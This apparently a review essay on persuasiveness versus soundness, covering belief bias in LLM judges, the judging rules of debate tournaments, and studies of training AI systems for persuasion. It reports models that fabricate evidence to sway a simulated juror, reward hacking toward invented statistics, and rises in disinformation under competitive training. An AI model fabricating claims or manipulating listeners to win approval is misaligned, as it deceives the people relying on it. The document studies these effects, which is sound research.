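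Using prior beliefs isn't always a mistake. Hahn and Oaksford's Bayesian formula, for example, starts from the reader's prior belief. Prior beliefs can also be relevant to the separate question of how well the evidence supports the conclusion, because a reader with good reason to think a claim is false has some reason to doubt a statistic that supports it. The students in the syllogism experiments had no such reason for doubt, because they were told to assume that everything in the passage was true.

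### Assertions that models believe

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models for belief bias. Their dataset, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims. Of these claims, 473 are subjective, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful.

The simplest test uses assertions with no supporting reasons. For example, a model rated the persuasiveness of "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" as 1 on a scale of 1 to 7. When "cannot" replaced "can", it gave the sentence a 6 and praised its "reliance on evidence". Neither sentence contains any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

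All 15 models showed the bias. Zahraei and colleagues list average gaps on harmful claims for 12 models, from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya Expanse 8B. The largest gap was 3.4 points, for the open model Tulu 3 on misinformation. The researchers tried four prompts, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None of the prompts removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation, and explicit instructions to set beliefs aside widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions.

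A sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so a judge of soundness who knows that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19 is right to mark down any argument that it does. But a true conclusion doesn't show that an argument is good. The bare statement that bleach is no cure deserves a low score for reasoning because it offers none, so for a judge of soundness, the 6 is the mistaken score. It is also a mistake for a judge of rhetoric, unless "persuasive" just means that most people would accept the sentence.

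When models scored a bare assertion at 5 or more out of 7, they often recognised that the evidence was missing. Zahraei and colleagues sorted the explanations that eight models gave for such scores. In 88% of cases, the model acknowledged the lack of evidence. One model, for example, gave a sentence 6 as a "generally accepted truth" while noting that it "lacks supporting evidence". In another 11%, the model referred vaguely to experts or a consensus, and in 1% it cited specific studies that weren't in the text.

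The bias also appeared in more ordinary judging tasks, which used 200 claims and seven models. Well-written essays lost 0.24 to 3.40 points, depending on the model, for reaching a harmful conclusion. When two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, the one on the true side scored 0.36 to 2.22 points higher. These results are less clear-cut than those for bare assertions, because two essays can have the same structure while one has worse premises. Asking for explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions. For OLMo 3 7B, the gap in debates about harmful claims rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

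Giving model judges a reference answer may not stop them from favoring arguments they already agree with. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that model judges' scores become unreliable when the reference answer conflicts with what the models have learned.

Most of the models Zahraei and colleagues list are small, and none is among the strongest of late 2026, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about the best current judges.

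### A man who doesn't exist

These models may have favoured claims because they were true, which would not be a flaw. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues invented a man called Dr. Soriel Anvik and trained OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and, separately, on 836 documents criticising him. Since Anvik doesn't exist, neither set of documents could make the model more accurate about him, and any change in its ratings must come from the training.

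After the favourable training, the score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and the score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After the unfavourable training, the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7, and the score for "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" fell from 7 to 1. These are the most dramatic examples, and the average reported changes were about 1.0 to 1.7 points. The model's scores seem to have been erratic before the training, since a bare assertion about Anvik could start at either 1 or 7. But the two trainings pushed the scores in opposite directions, which general damage to the model would not explain.

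The experiment shows that even beliefs with no basis in fact change a judge's scores. It doesn't show that models treat true beliefs differently. A model can only use what it has learned, and to a model, documents praising Anvik are much like documents about a real person. A judge that rewards agreement will usually favour the truth if most of its beliefs are true, but will favour a company if someone trains it on that company's publicity.

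Truth also can't explain some of the results from a second dataset, RevealQA. It has 2,947 pairs of assertions that differ only in the group they mention, drawn from 81 social groups. Gemma 2 9B gave a score of 7 to "Black people should be allowed to own property" and 1 to the same sentence about white people, with the explanation that the second sentence "perpetuates racism". The two statements are equally reasonable. The low score seems to reflect what such a sentence might imply about the person saying it.

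### Where the bias grew

To see when the bias develops, Zahraei and colleagues tested Tulu 3 after each of three training stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains it on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The table gives the average gap over the four prompts.

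| After this stage | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| DPO | 2.40 | 3.24 |
| Verifiable rewards | 2.41 | 3.17 |

They call DPO the critical stage for amplifying the bias, and it did add 0.5 to 0.8 points. But at least three quarters of the final gap was there before DPO. The comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of that earlier gap came from the model's initial training on ordinary text. They also argue that the bias came from the training data rather than the optimisation method, because it persisted through all three stages. That doesn't follow, because both the data and the method changed from stage to stage.

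### Debaters who argue for what they believe

The arguer's beliefs can matter as well as the judge's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, about 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against their own views, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners. All four models did better when arguing for their own views.

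GPT-5-chat then compared arguments that each model had written for and against its own view on a question. Without being told which was which, GPT-5-chat generally rated the argument against the model's view higher, especially for clarity and relevance. The models therefore won more often with arguments that another judge rated worse.

Carro and colleagues interpret the debate results as evidence that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. To explain the quality ratings, they suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people. A simpler explanation for the wins is that the judge favored the side it already agreed with. On a given question, it picked the same side in 78% to 86% of verdicts, depending on the format, regardless of who was arguing. If these figures are the share of verdicts for the more successful side, random verdicts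 would give roughly 58% to 64%. Models trained on similar text probably share many opinions, so a debater defending its own view would often be defending the judge's too. However, nobody measured the judge's beliefs, and some of the dilemmas may have had one side that was easier to defend.

Similarly, Durmus and Cardie (2019) found in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* that human readers' prior beliefs mattered more than the debaters' language in online debates. When a description of the judge suggested that it disagreed with the model debaters, they often tried to exploit this by arguing for the judge's side instead of their own.

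GPT-5-chat's preferences suggest that not all judges favor arguments they agree with. If it shared the debaters' opinions and rewarded agreement, it should have preferred the arguments for their own views, but it didn't. This may be because it compared arguments on specific qualities instead of giving an overall verdict, or because it is less biased than the models that gave high scores to bare assertions.

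### Who seems to have written it

Readers can also favour an argument because of its supposed author. In *Label Over Logic?*, 505 Americans each rated the logical accuracy of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. Four groups saw a label describing the author, and a fifth saw no label. People had actually written all the comments with AI assistance.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
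|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84 and scored about the same under every label. So the gap between good and bad reasoning shrank from about 1.4 points without a label to about 0.5 when readers thought a person was the main author. The two groups that gave higher ratings also finished about three minutes sooner. They may have read less carefully, which would mostly benefit flawed comments. In the syllogism experiments, too, a believable conclusion mainly helped bad arguments.

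The labels had little effect on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all rated fallacious comments lower than good ones. The gap was 1.24 points for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. Readers who saw no label showed a larger gap than any of the three models.

Labels sometimes affect models' judgments. *Label Effects* (2026) found that labels affected the trust ratings of both people and model judges. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), two model judges comparing pairs of responses most favoured those labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, then an unknown author's. Their explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

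### Right answers without good judgement

So a judge can prefer true conclusions and still miss bad reasoning. Suppose a judge ignores the arguments in a debate and always votes for the side it already believes, and 90% of its beliefs are true. It will pick the correct side 90% of the time, which would look impressive in most tests. But it will be wrong whenever its belief is false, which is when it most needed to consider the arguments. It would also give the plain and polished speed-limit arguments the same score, because they have the same conclusion.

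## What do the judging rules of competitive debate reward?

As Alexander Deane explains in *The Debating Handbook*, organisers of debating tournaments allot sides at random, so speakers often argue against their own beliefs. Tournaments therefore have to stop judges from voting for whatever they already believe. The judges have to decide which team argued better, whichever side is right.

The World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) is the best-known international contest for students. More than 320 teams competed in the latest one, in Sofia (Achte Minute, 2026, *Sydney und Belgrade gewinnen WUDC 2026*). Each debate has two teams of two speakers on each side. The teams learn the topic 15 minutes beforehand, each speaker talks for seven minutes, and the judges then rank the four teams.

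The first edition of WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* dates from the 2015 championship in Malaysia. WUDC overhauled it in 2021, and the Sofia organisers have updated it since. At least two ideas from the 2015 edition have lasted. A guide to the same format from Oxford Schools, a British competition, dates from after the 2024 Olympics, and it uses the same imagined judge and also doesn't treat unanswered claims as conceded.

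### A voter who isn't fooled

Under the 2015 rules, judges assess speeches as a hypothetical "ordinary intelligent voter" would. This voter follows the news, has no specialist knowledge or fixed view of the topic, and "isn't convinced by sophistry, deception or logical fallacies". Judges should give little credit to mere appeals to emotion or authority, unless these have a rational bearing on the argument.

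The WUDC rules bring persuasiveness much closer to cogency than usual. In the 15-dimension scheme, an argument is effective if it persuades its target audience, even if the audience should have known better. WUDC specifically forbids judges to credit irrational rabble-rousing just because the voter would have fallen for it, whereas IBM's annotators had no such rule.

The rules also limit how far delivery can make up for poor reasoning. Under WUDC rules, an argument's persuasiveness depends on the plausible reasons for thinking it true and important (its "matter") and on how clearly and powerfully the speaker explains them (its "manner"). Judges don't mark the two separately, and they give no credit for a powerful sentence without a reason or for a reason that nobody can understand.

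Judges at the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), by contrast, give separate marks: up to 40 for content, 40 for style and 20 for strategy. If one speaker gets 31 for content and 28 for style, and another gets 29 and 32 with the same strategy mark, the speaker with the weaker content finishes two points ahead. In *Notes for Adjudicators*, Erskine, Dixon and colleagues (1995) told World Schools judges to weigh arguments apart from "the magnificence of the orator", but good oratory can still earn style marks.

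Wording matters even under WUDC's rules. One example in the manual compares a bland phrase about rising "subsistence level deprivation" with a statement that a policy will push very poor people into life-threatening poverty. WUDC prefers the second because it conveys what is at stake. That is reasonable if the policy would put lives at risk, but a speaker who exaggerates the danger could benefit too.

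The imagined voter is a weaker check on facts. Judges have to accept what speakers tell them unless it contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible, and Oxford Schools requires them to set aside their expertise. In WSDC's 2023 training, a judge who knows that a figure is false may not correct it if the other team let it pass. The experts who rated cogency could accept a premise if they saw no reason to disbelieve it, whereas a debate judge may have to accept one despite a good reason to disbelieve it. The rule is meant to be fair, so that a team doesn't lose because its judge is an economist, but it also means that a team can get credit for a premise the judge knows is false.

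### When nobody answers a claim

Debate formats differ most in how they treat an argument that the other side ignores. In the WUDC format, an unanswered argument keeps whatever strength it had, and judges don't have to treat it as proved. They should give it at least some credit unless it's wildly implausible, and a team whose good arguments everyone ignored should often beat the teams opposite.

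In US policy debate, judges conventionally treat a "dropped" argument, one the other team didn't answer, as conceded, although many will still disregard a claim made without any reason. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes this format in detail. The affirmative team proposes a plan, the negative team attacks it, and a rebuttal has to respond to every argument in the preceding speech. Debaters support their claims with "cards", which are highlighted quotations from published sources with a full citation and a one-line summary called a tag. Many debaters read cards aloud at great speed, which they call "spreading".

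Speaking quickly gives debaters an advantage if unanswered arguments count as conceded. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to make an argument and 30 seconds to refute one. An eight-minute speech then has room for 32 arguments, but an eight-minute reply can answer only 16 of them, so the other 16 are conceded.

The other main US formats differ in how far they follow policy debate. Lincoln–Douglas is a one-on-one debate, traditionally about values, but many judges on the national circuit accept fast delivery and treat dropped arguments as conceded. Public Forum has teams of two and was designed for judges without debate training, who may not follow a very fast speech or know that silence counts as agreement. The Reagan Foundation's *Official Judge Handbook* similarly has judges in the foundation's own contest play the "average American voter" and lower the scores of debaters who use debate terminology.

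To see what difference the rules make, suppose the government side in a debate about the speed limit uses the polished argument's evidence. It says that the next town lowered its limit last spring and no child has died there since, so lowering ours will save lives. The opposition doesn't respond to this, but argues that drivers will switch to a side street without a pavement, and explains why in some detail. The government partly answers that argument. A judge could score each claim by multiplying its importance, out of 10, by how far the judge accepts it. The numbers here are made up, and neither format requires judges to calculate anything.

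| Rule for unanswered claims | Government's claim | Opposition's claim | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceded (policy) | 1.0 × 10 = 10 | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | Government |
| Keeps its own strength (WUDC) | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | Opposition |

The WUDC judge reaches a better verdict on this evidence, because one year in one town is a poor reason to expect fewer deaths. But that verdict depends on the judge accepting the government's claim at only 0.3. At 0.5, the government would win under both rules. WUDC's instructions don't settle how far to accept the claim, because the imagined voter sees through fallacies, but judges should apply only "very minimal standards" when assessing how well a reason supports a claim. A cautious judge might therefore give the false-cause argument more credit than it deserves and penalize the opposition for not answering it.

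If the government side had invented the next town's record, policy debate might have handled this better. Its debaters would normally need to quote a cited source, although the source could still be poor or their summary could exaggerate it. WUDC debaters prepare without internet access, so they rely on memory and can't look up their opponents' claims. In terms of cogency, policy debate requires more evidence that the premises are acceptable, while WUDC gives judges more freedom to consider whether the premises are sufficient to support the conclusion.

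Sometimes a WUDC team has no chance to reply, for example when a later speaker explains an argument in a new way. Judges then have to estimate how well the argument would have survived a challenge. This comes close to scoring soundness directly, but the 2015 manual calls such estimates a last resort.

### Does debate teach sophistry or discipline?

Critics of debate can point out that debaters start from a conclusion and look for reasons to support it. The essay *A Rational Argument* makes this objection to political campaigns. If a campaign publishes a candidate's questionnaire answers only when they look good, voters can't take the published answers at face value, because they have to guess what the campaign left out. The same applies to a debater who mentions only the studies that help. And since a debater's side is random, their support for it isn't evidence for it.

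In a debate, unlike a one-sided campaign, an opponent gains by pointing out what the speaker omitted. This is only a partial defence against omissions, because an opponent with 15 minutes to prepare may well not know what was left out.

Winning a debate is also weak evidence of being right. The Centre for Human Rights' *Instructions to judges*, written for a moot court (a contest in which students argue an imaginary legal case), says that marks must not reflect the merits of the case, because teams can't choose their side. A team may therefore lose the argument but win the session. This is acceptable in a tournament, but not when debates between AI systems are used to find out which answer is true.

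The best argument for these norms is that assigning sides at random makes reasoning easier to judge. A judge who hears good speakers on both sides of many topics gets practice separating the quality of a case from its conclusion. Judges also have to explain their decisions, whereas IBM's annotators only had to answer yes or no. WSDC requires feedback in the room right after the round, where the losing team can object that the judges missed a point.

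The reasons judges give may not be the real ones. In *The Silent Judge*, language-model judges were influenced by labels that their explanations almost never mentioned, and people may not know what influenced them either. Telling judges to set aside their own views also has limits. In Deans-Browne's experiment, beliefs still affected the ratings despite similar instructions. Trained judges who have to defend their decisions might do better, but the rules alone don't show that they do.

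The same goes for accent and fluency. WUDC lets judges mark down a strong accent only if they can't understand the speaker despite their best efforts, and the Centre for Human Rights tells moot-court judges not to let fluency in English determine marks. WUDC also has separate finals for speakers of English as a second and as a foreign language. In Sofia, teams from Belgrade won both, while a Sydney team won the open final. Separate finals suggest that organisers see a language disadvantage, but it could exist even with fair judges, because some speakers find it harder to explain their reasons in English. A better test of bias would have judges score recordings of the same speech in different accents.

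Speaking position is hard to study for a similar reason. If teams that speak last win more often, judges may be favouring the arguments they heard most recently, or those teams may have had more to reply to.

### Models as judges of speeches

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 631 opening speeches, averaging 614 words, that IBM had collected to evaluate Project Debater. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches. The rest came from Project Debater and other automatic methods, some of which stitched together arguments by people. Fifteen experienced raters had scored each speech from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was "a good opening speech for supporting the topic". Like the scores for IBM's short arguments, these scores combine reasoning, style and factual accuracy in one number.

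Some models, including Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with individual raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. When the researchers averaged the scores for each of the eight sources of speeches, the averages from five of the strongest model judges correlated with people's at 0.85 to 0.92. The smallest models did badly, and o3, one of the most capable models tested, also matched people's scores for individual speeches poorly.

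The better judges also gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 1.5, almost two points below people's average. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging 15 people's ratings smooths out individual extremes. Averaging could hide one harsh rater, but it doesn't explain why strong models from several companies all showed the same pattern of low scores.

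The models may have been right about soundness. Sternlicht and colleagues describe GPT-2's speeches as likely to be fluent but weakly argued, yet people still gave them more than 3 out of 5. If the raters credited fluent speeches with arguments they didn't contain, a model that matched their scores more closely would be a worse judge of reasoning. We can't tell from the overall score whether the models marked the speeches down for weak arguments or for style.

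Five strong judges then rated 152 new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. Three of the judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B, came from other companies, so favouritism towards their own company's model can't explain their ratings. But no people rated the new speeches. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1 wrote organised paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. The most common praise for the GPT-4.1 speeches in Llama's explanations was that they were coherent and clear, which could reflect a preference for their organisation, for better arguments, or both.

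### A model that wins policy debates

Roush and colleagues built DeepDebater, a system that runs a whole policy debate. It divides the work among teams of agents, all using the small model GPT-4.1-mini. To write a disadvantage, an argument that the plan would cause a new problem, agents look for evidence that the problem isn't happening already, that the plan would trigger it, and that the consequences would be serious. They search more than 3 million cards that students used in real tournaments, and a reviewing agent criticises the drafts.

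A Gemini model judged 20 simulated rounds and picked DeepDebater as the winner in 17 of them (85%). DeepDebater won nine of ten rounds as the negative team and eight of ten as the affirmative. With so few rounds, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

These weren't ordinary victories over human debaters. People had written the opposing side's opening speech, but they are not described as giving any of its later speeches, where a debater would answer DeepDebater's attacks and exploit what it dropped. The judge also read transcripts, so it had no trouble following fast delivery. In its explanations, the judge often praised DeepDebater's dense evidence and line-by-line replies. Policy debate's rule on dropped arguments encourages both, but a judge can notice that a speech answered every point without checking whether the answers were good.

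Roush and colleagues also had Claude and GPT-4.1 judge the same transcripts, and report success rates of 80% and 83%. But 83% of 20 rounds is 16.6 wins, so that figure can't come from a single win-or-loss verdict per round. The reported agreement between Claude and Gemini (a kappa of 0.75) doesn't fit single verdicts either. With 17 wins from one judge and 16 from the other, kappa would be 0.83 if they disagreed on one round and 0.48 if they disagreed on three, and no value in between is possible.

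In the closest test of soundness, five experienced coaches rated three of DeepDebater's arguments for a plan and three by human debaters, without knowing which were which. DeepDebater scored higher for quality (4.32 against 3.65 out of 5), for factual accuracy (4.45 against 3.98), and for how faithfully its tags summarised the cards (4.81 against 4.05). The last result suggests that it exaggerated its sources less than human debaters did, but the sample is too small to say how often, even with the exercise repeated three times.

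## What happens when an AI system is trained to be persuasive?

The simplest way to make a system more persuasive is to have it write several arguments and keep the one with the highest score. Whether this makes the arguments more or less sound depends on how soundness and style are related among the candidates. Suppose an argument's score is

score = 0.6 × soundness + 0.8 × style

where soundness and style both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are unrelated, the score follows the same curve, and the best of 16 arguments scores 1.77 standard deviations above average. Picking it raises soundness by 0.6 × 1.77, or about 1.06 standard deviations, and style by about 1.41. So a scorer that gives more weight to style can still pick out much sounder arguments.

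If soundness and style have a correlation of *r*, the average result is

change in soundness = 1.77 × (0.6 + 0.8r) / √(1 + 0.96r)

where the square root is the standard deviation of the score. In Gienapp's corpus, crowd scores for logic and rhetoric correlated at 0.63. With that correlation, picking the best of 16 would raise soundness by about 1.5 standard deviations. With a correlation of −0.8, soundness would fall by about 0.15 while style rose by 1.17. Soundness falls whenever 0.6 + 0.8*r* is below zero, which means a correlation below −0.75. If soundness had the larger weight, no correlation would be low enough to make it fall.

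A fall is possible despite the positive correlations in human ratings, because those corpora mix many writers, and a good writer is often better at both reasoning and style. Here all 16 candidates come from one system writing on one topic, perhaps with a word limit, so a sentence about a parent's grief may replace one about traffic. That would lower the correlation and could make it negative. *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026) reports that picking the best of several candidates can make flawed arguments seem more credible to groups of language models.

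If the score is used just to select arguments, soundness falls only if the score is already negatively correlated with soundness among the candidates, so a test on those candidates would reveal the problem. Training can lead to reward hacking that such a test would miss. Suppose one argument in 100 contains an invented statistic, and these arguments always get the top score. The highest-scoring of 16 arguments will contain an invented statistic about 15% of the time. If the developers train the system to imitate the winners, about 15% of its new arguments will contain one, and so will the highest-scoring of 16 new arguments 92% of the time.

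Training can also create a trade-off between persuasiveness and soundness where none existed. A system that leaves out good reasons can raise its score by adding them. Once it has used all the good reasons it can find, it may be able to raise its score further only by changing the wording or making things up.

### A prosecutor and a juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence easy to identify. The prosecutor sees the list and makes three speeches. After each one, a juror, played by another language model, states the probability that the defendant is guilty. There is no defence lawyer. The prosecutor's reward is

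reward = juror's final belief − juror's starting belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score is for laying out the answer correctly. The prompt tells the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward doesn't depend on honesty.

The team trained two prosecutors, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. In the harder version, the juror starts out 10% sure of guilt and is told to demand overwhelming, corroborated evidence. Before training, the 4B model raised the juror's belief by an average of 49 percentage points and the 8B model by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, which left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average. With an average that high, the juror can have leaned towards innocence in at most about 8% of cases, so its verdict was almost useless for telling a strong case from a weak one.

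The prosecutors' fabricated claims about evidence also rose from about one per case to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained 4B model cited a handwritten note and a pub's "surveillance video". Neither was in the evidence, and every trial in the collection dates from 1913 or earlier, before surveillance video existed.

Demanding stronger evidence seems to have encouraged fabrication. When the models trained against a neutral juror, who started at 50%, the trained prosecutor fabricated at least one claim in 73% of its cases. With the stubborn juror, it did so in nearly all of them. Both models also fabricated more after training in two settings that weren't part of it, one in which a seller invites a buyer to view a house and one in which a nutritionist advises a patient. The 8B model's count more than doubled there.

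Wei and colleagues also classed 11 strategies as misaligned and counted how many of them the prosecutors used in each case. The average rose by more than 25%. This is harder to interpret than the number of fabrications. One of the 11 is "belief coercion", such as claiming that the evidence pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%. That seems only mildly objectionable, especially since the prompt describes a juror who updates probabilities. Meanwhile, the 31 permitted strategies include time pressure and playing to confirmation bias, which don't make an argument sounder.

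Logical appeals were also associated with a higher final belief in the team's analysis of 8,800 sets of speeches, which adjusted for differences between cases, prompts and models. Fabrication and misrepresenting real evidence were among the strategies with the strongest associations. The prosecutors could therefore have earned some reward by reasoning better, but nothing in the reward favoured reasoning over fabrication. These associations may not be causal, because a longer speech has room for more strategies of every kind and may also persuade more.

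The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A juror who believes this should take a written confession seriously, so being persuaded by one didn't necessarily make the juror gullible. The experiment therefore shows how a persuader can exploit a judge who trusts its instructions, and probably overstates how well fabrication would work on a judge with reason to be suspicious.

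The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as the juror and as the auditor that counted fabrications. This overlap is less of a problem because the auditor had the evidence list and the juror didn't. If the model has blind spots, the auditor would probably miss some fabrications, making the count too low. People who checked the auditor's verdicts on 30 transcripts agreed with 95% of them (kappa = 0.81). But they reviewed its verdicts instead of making their own, and none of the 30 transcripts came from a model trained only to shift belief.

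Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes rather than lies. The team asked the prosecutors whether claims they had invented were true. Training made the prosecutors worse at recognising these fabrications, even though the later ones were generally easier to spot. They also made more errors when asked mid-trial than when asked the question on its own. In a further experiment, teaching the models to recognise fabrications did little to stop them from fabricating.

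A reward for shifting belief is the same whether the new belief is true or false. In the Old Bailey experiment, the prosecutor would get the same reward for convincing the juror of a defendant's guilt whether the defendant was guilty or innocent. The title of a related 2026 paper by Bozdag and colleagues, *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs*, describes the danger for model listeners.

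### Rewarding each step towards agreement

Training for persuasion can also teach tactics that look quite reasonable. In Liu, Shen and colleagues' *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model tries to persuade a simulated person who has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a dislike of pressure. The topics include healthcare, money and work. After each exchange, the software asks the listener model three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it is becoming more open to the proposal. The questions never enter the conversation. The listener's belief *B* is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the three questions, and the reward for a turn is

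reward = (B after the turn − B before the turn) / 2

If a reply moves *B* from −0.6 to 0, it earns a reward of 0.3. Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to half the difference between the final and initial belief. Like the prosecutor's reward, the total depends on the overall shift in belief, but each reply is also rewarded for the shift it caused.

The full method combined this belief reward with a reward for the final decision and a model judge's rating of the persuader's strategy. In 120 test scenarios, the listener fully accepted the proposal 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% after training without the belief reward. The best untrained model tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. After training on the belief reward alone, the listener fully accepted only 19.2% of the time and accepted with conditions another 37.5%. A listener can evidently report becoming more open without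 agreeing, so even a direct measure of belief is an imperfect measure of persuasion.

The trained model asked about the listener's concerns in about 80% of its opening messages, then moved on to specific plans and requests for a decision. A good doctor might do the same, but truth isn't part of the model's reward. Liu and colleagues also count any concrete figures or precedents that support the persuader as "evidence", whether or not they are real. Without something like the Old Bailey evidence lists, we can't tell how much of the model's success depended on invented details.

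### What persuades people?

Both of these experiments used models as listeners, and models are a poor substitute for people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models' judgements of whether an argument would change people's beliefs agreed only slightly with whether it had. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility than people did, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A prosecutor trained on human jurors might therefore rely less on invented documents and more on moving stories.

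Political conversations with people offer a more direct test. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The study measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

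One method in the study is a real example of the selection model. The team trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies, and this reward model selected one. The table compares this method with three other changes.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
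|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information (Llama 405B) | −0.73 | −2.51 |

The persuasion effects in the second and fourth rows are not statistically significant. The third row compares two releases of a commercial model, and OpenAI hasn't said what changed between them, so the lower accuracy may be unrelated to persuasion. The first row gives clearer evidence, and the drop in accuracy there is small, about one extra inaccurate claim in every 45.

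Information persuaded people most. Telling a model to use facts and evidence was 27% more effective than telling it to be as persuasive as possible, while telling it to use moral reframing was less effective. Prompts that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. This fits O'Keefe's finding that explicit, well-supported messages persuade slightly better. But people in a chat can't easily check a statistic, and when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

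The number of claims explains only a small part of the reward model's success. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. It must also have been selecting for something else, perhaps better-chosen evidence or a more confident tone.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracies were a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. When they compared conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive, and the instruction to fabricate didn't increase persuasion. That instruction is a weak test, because it made only one more claim in 40 inaccurate. These results differ from those of the Old Bailey experiment, in which fabrication was one of the strategies most associated with success. The juror in that experiment was told to trust the evidence, which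 may explain some of the difference.

Inaccurate claims can become much more common even as a by-product. The team estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training. The average persuasive effect would rise from 9.4 to 15.9 points, the number of claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.1, and the inaccurate share from 16.0% to 29.7%. Each conversation would then contain about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, and 6.6 inaccurate ones instead of 0.9.

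These models are from 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that AI was more persuasive than the human experts in text conversations.

### Competing for customers and voters

In politics and business, a message has to be more persuasive than a rival's. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had Qwen and Llama models with 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. A model wrote two messages from each source, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies who chose between them. The model then trained on the majority's choice and, in one version, also learned to predict the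 audience's comments. The table shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o detected each problem before and after the training that included predicting comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
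| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. The increases are less dramatic than the abstract suggests. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is about three extra posts in 100, while Llama's disinformation fell by about two in 100. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first result comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Populism also isn't necessarily unsound, since good evidence can support a populist complaint.

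Training made the messages slightly more persuasive. The trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of simulated choices, depending on the model and task. In the one test with people, participants also preferred the trained Llama's product description, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

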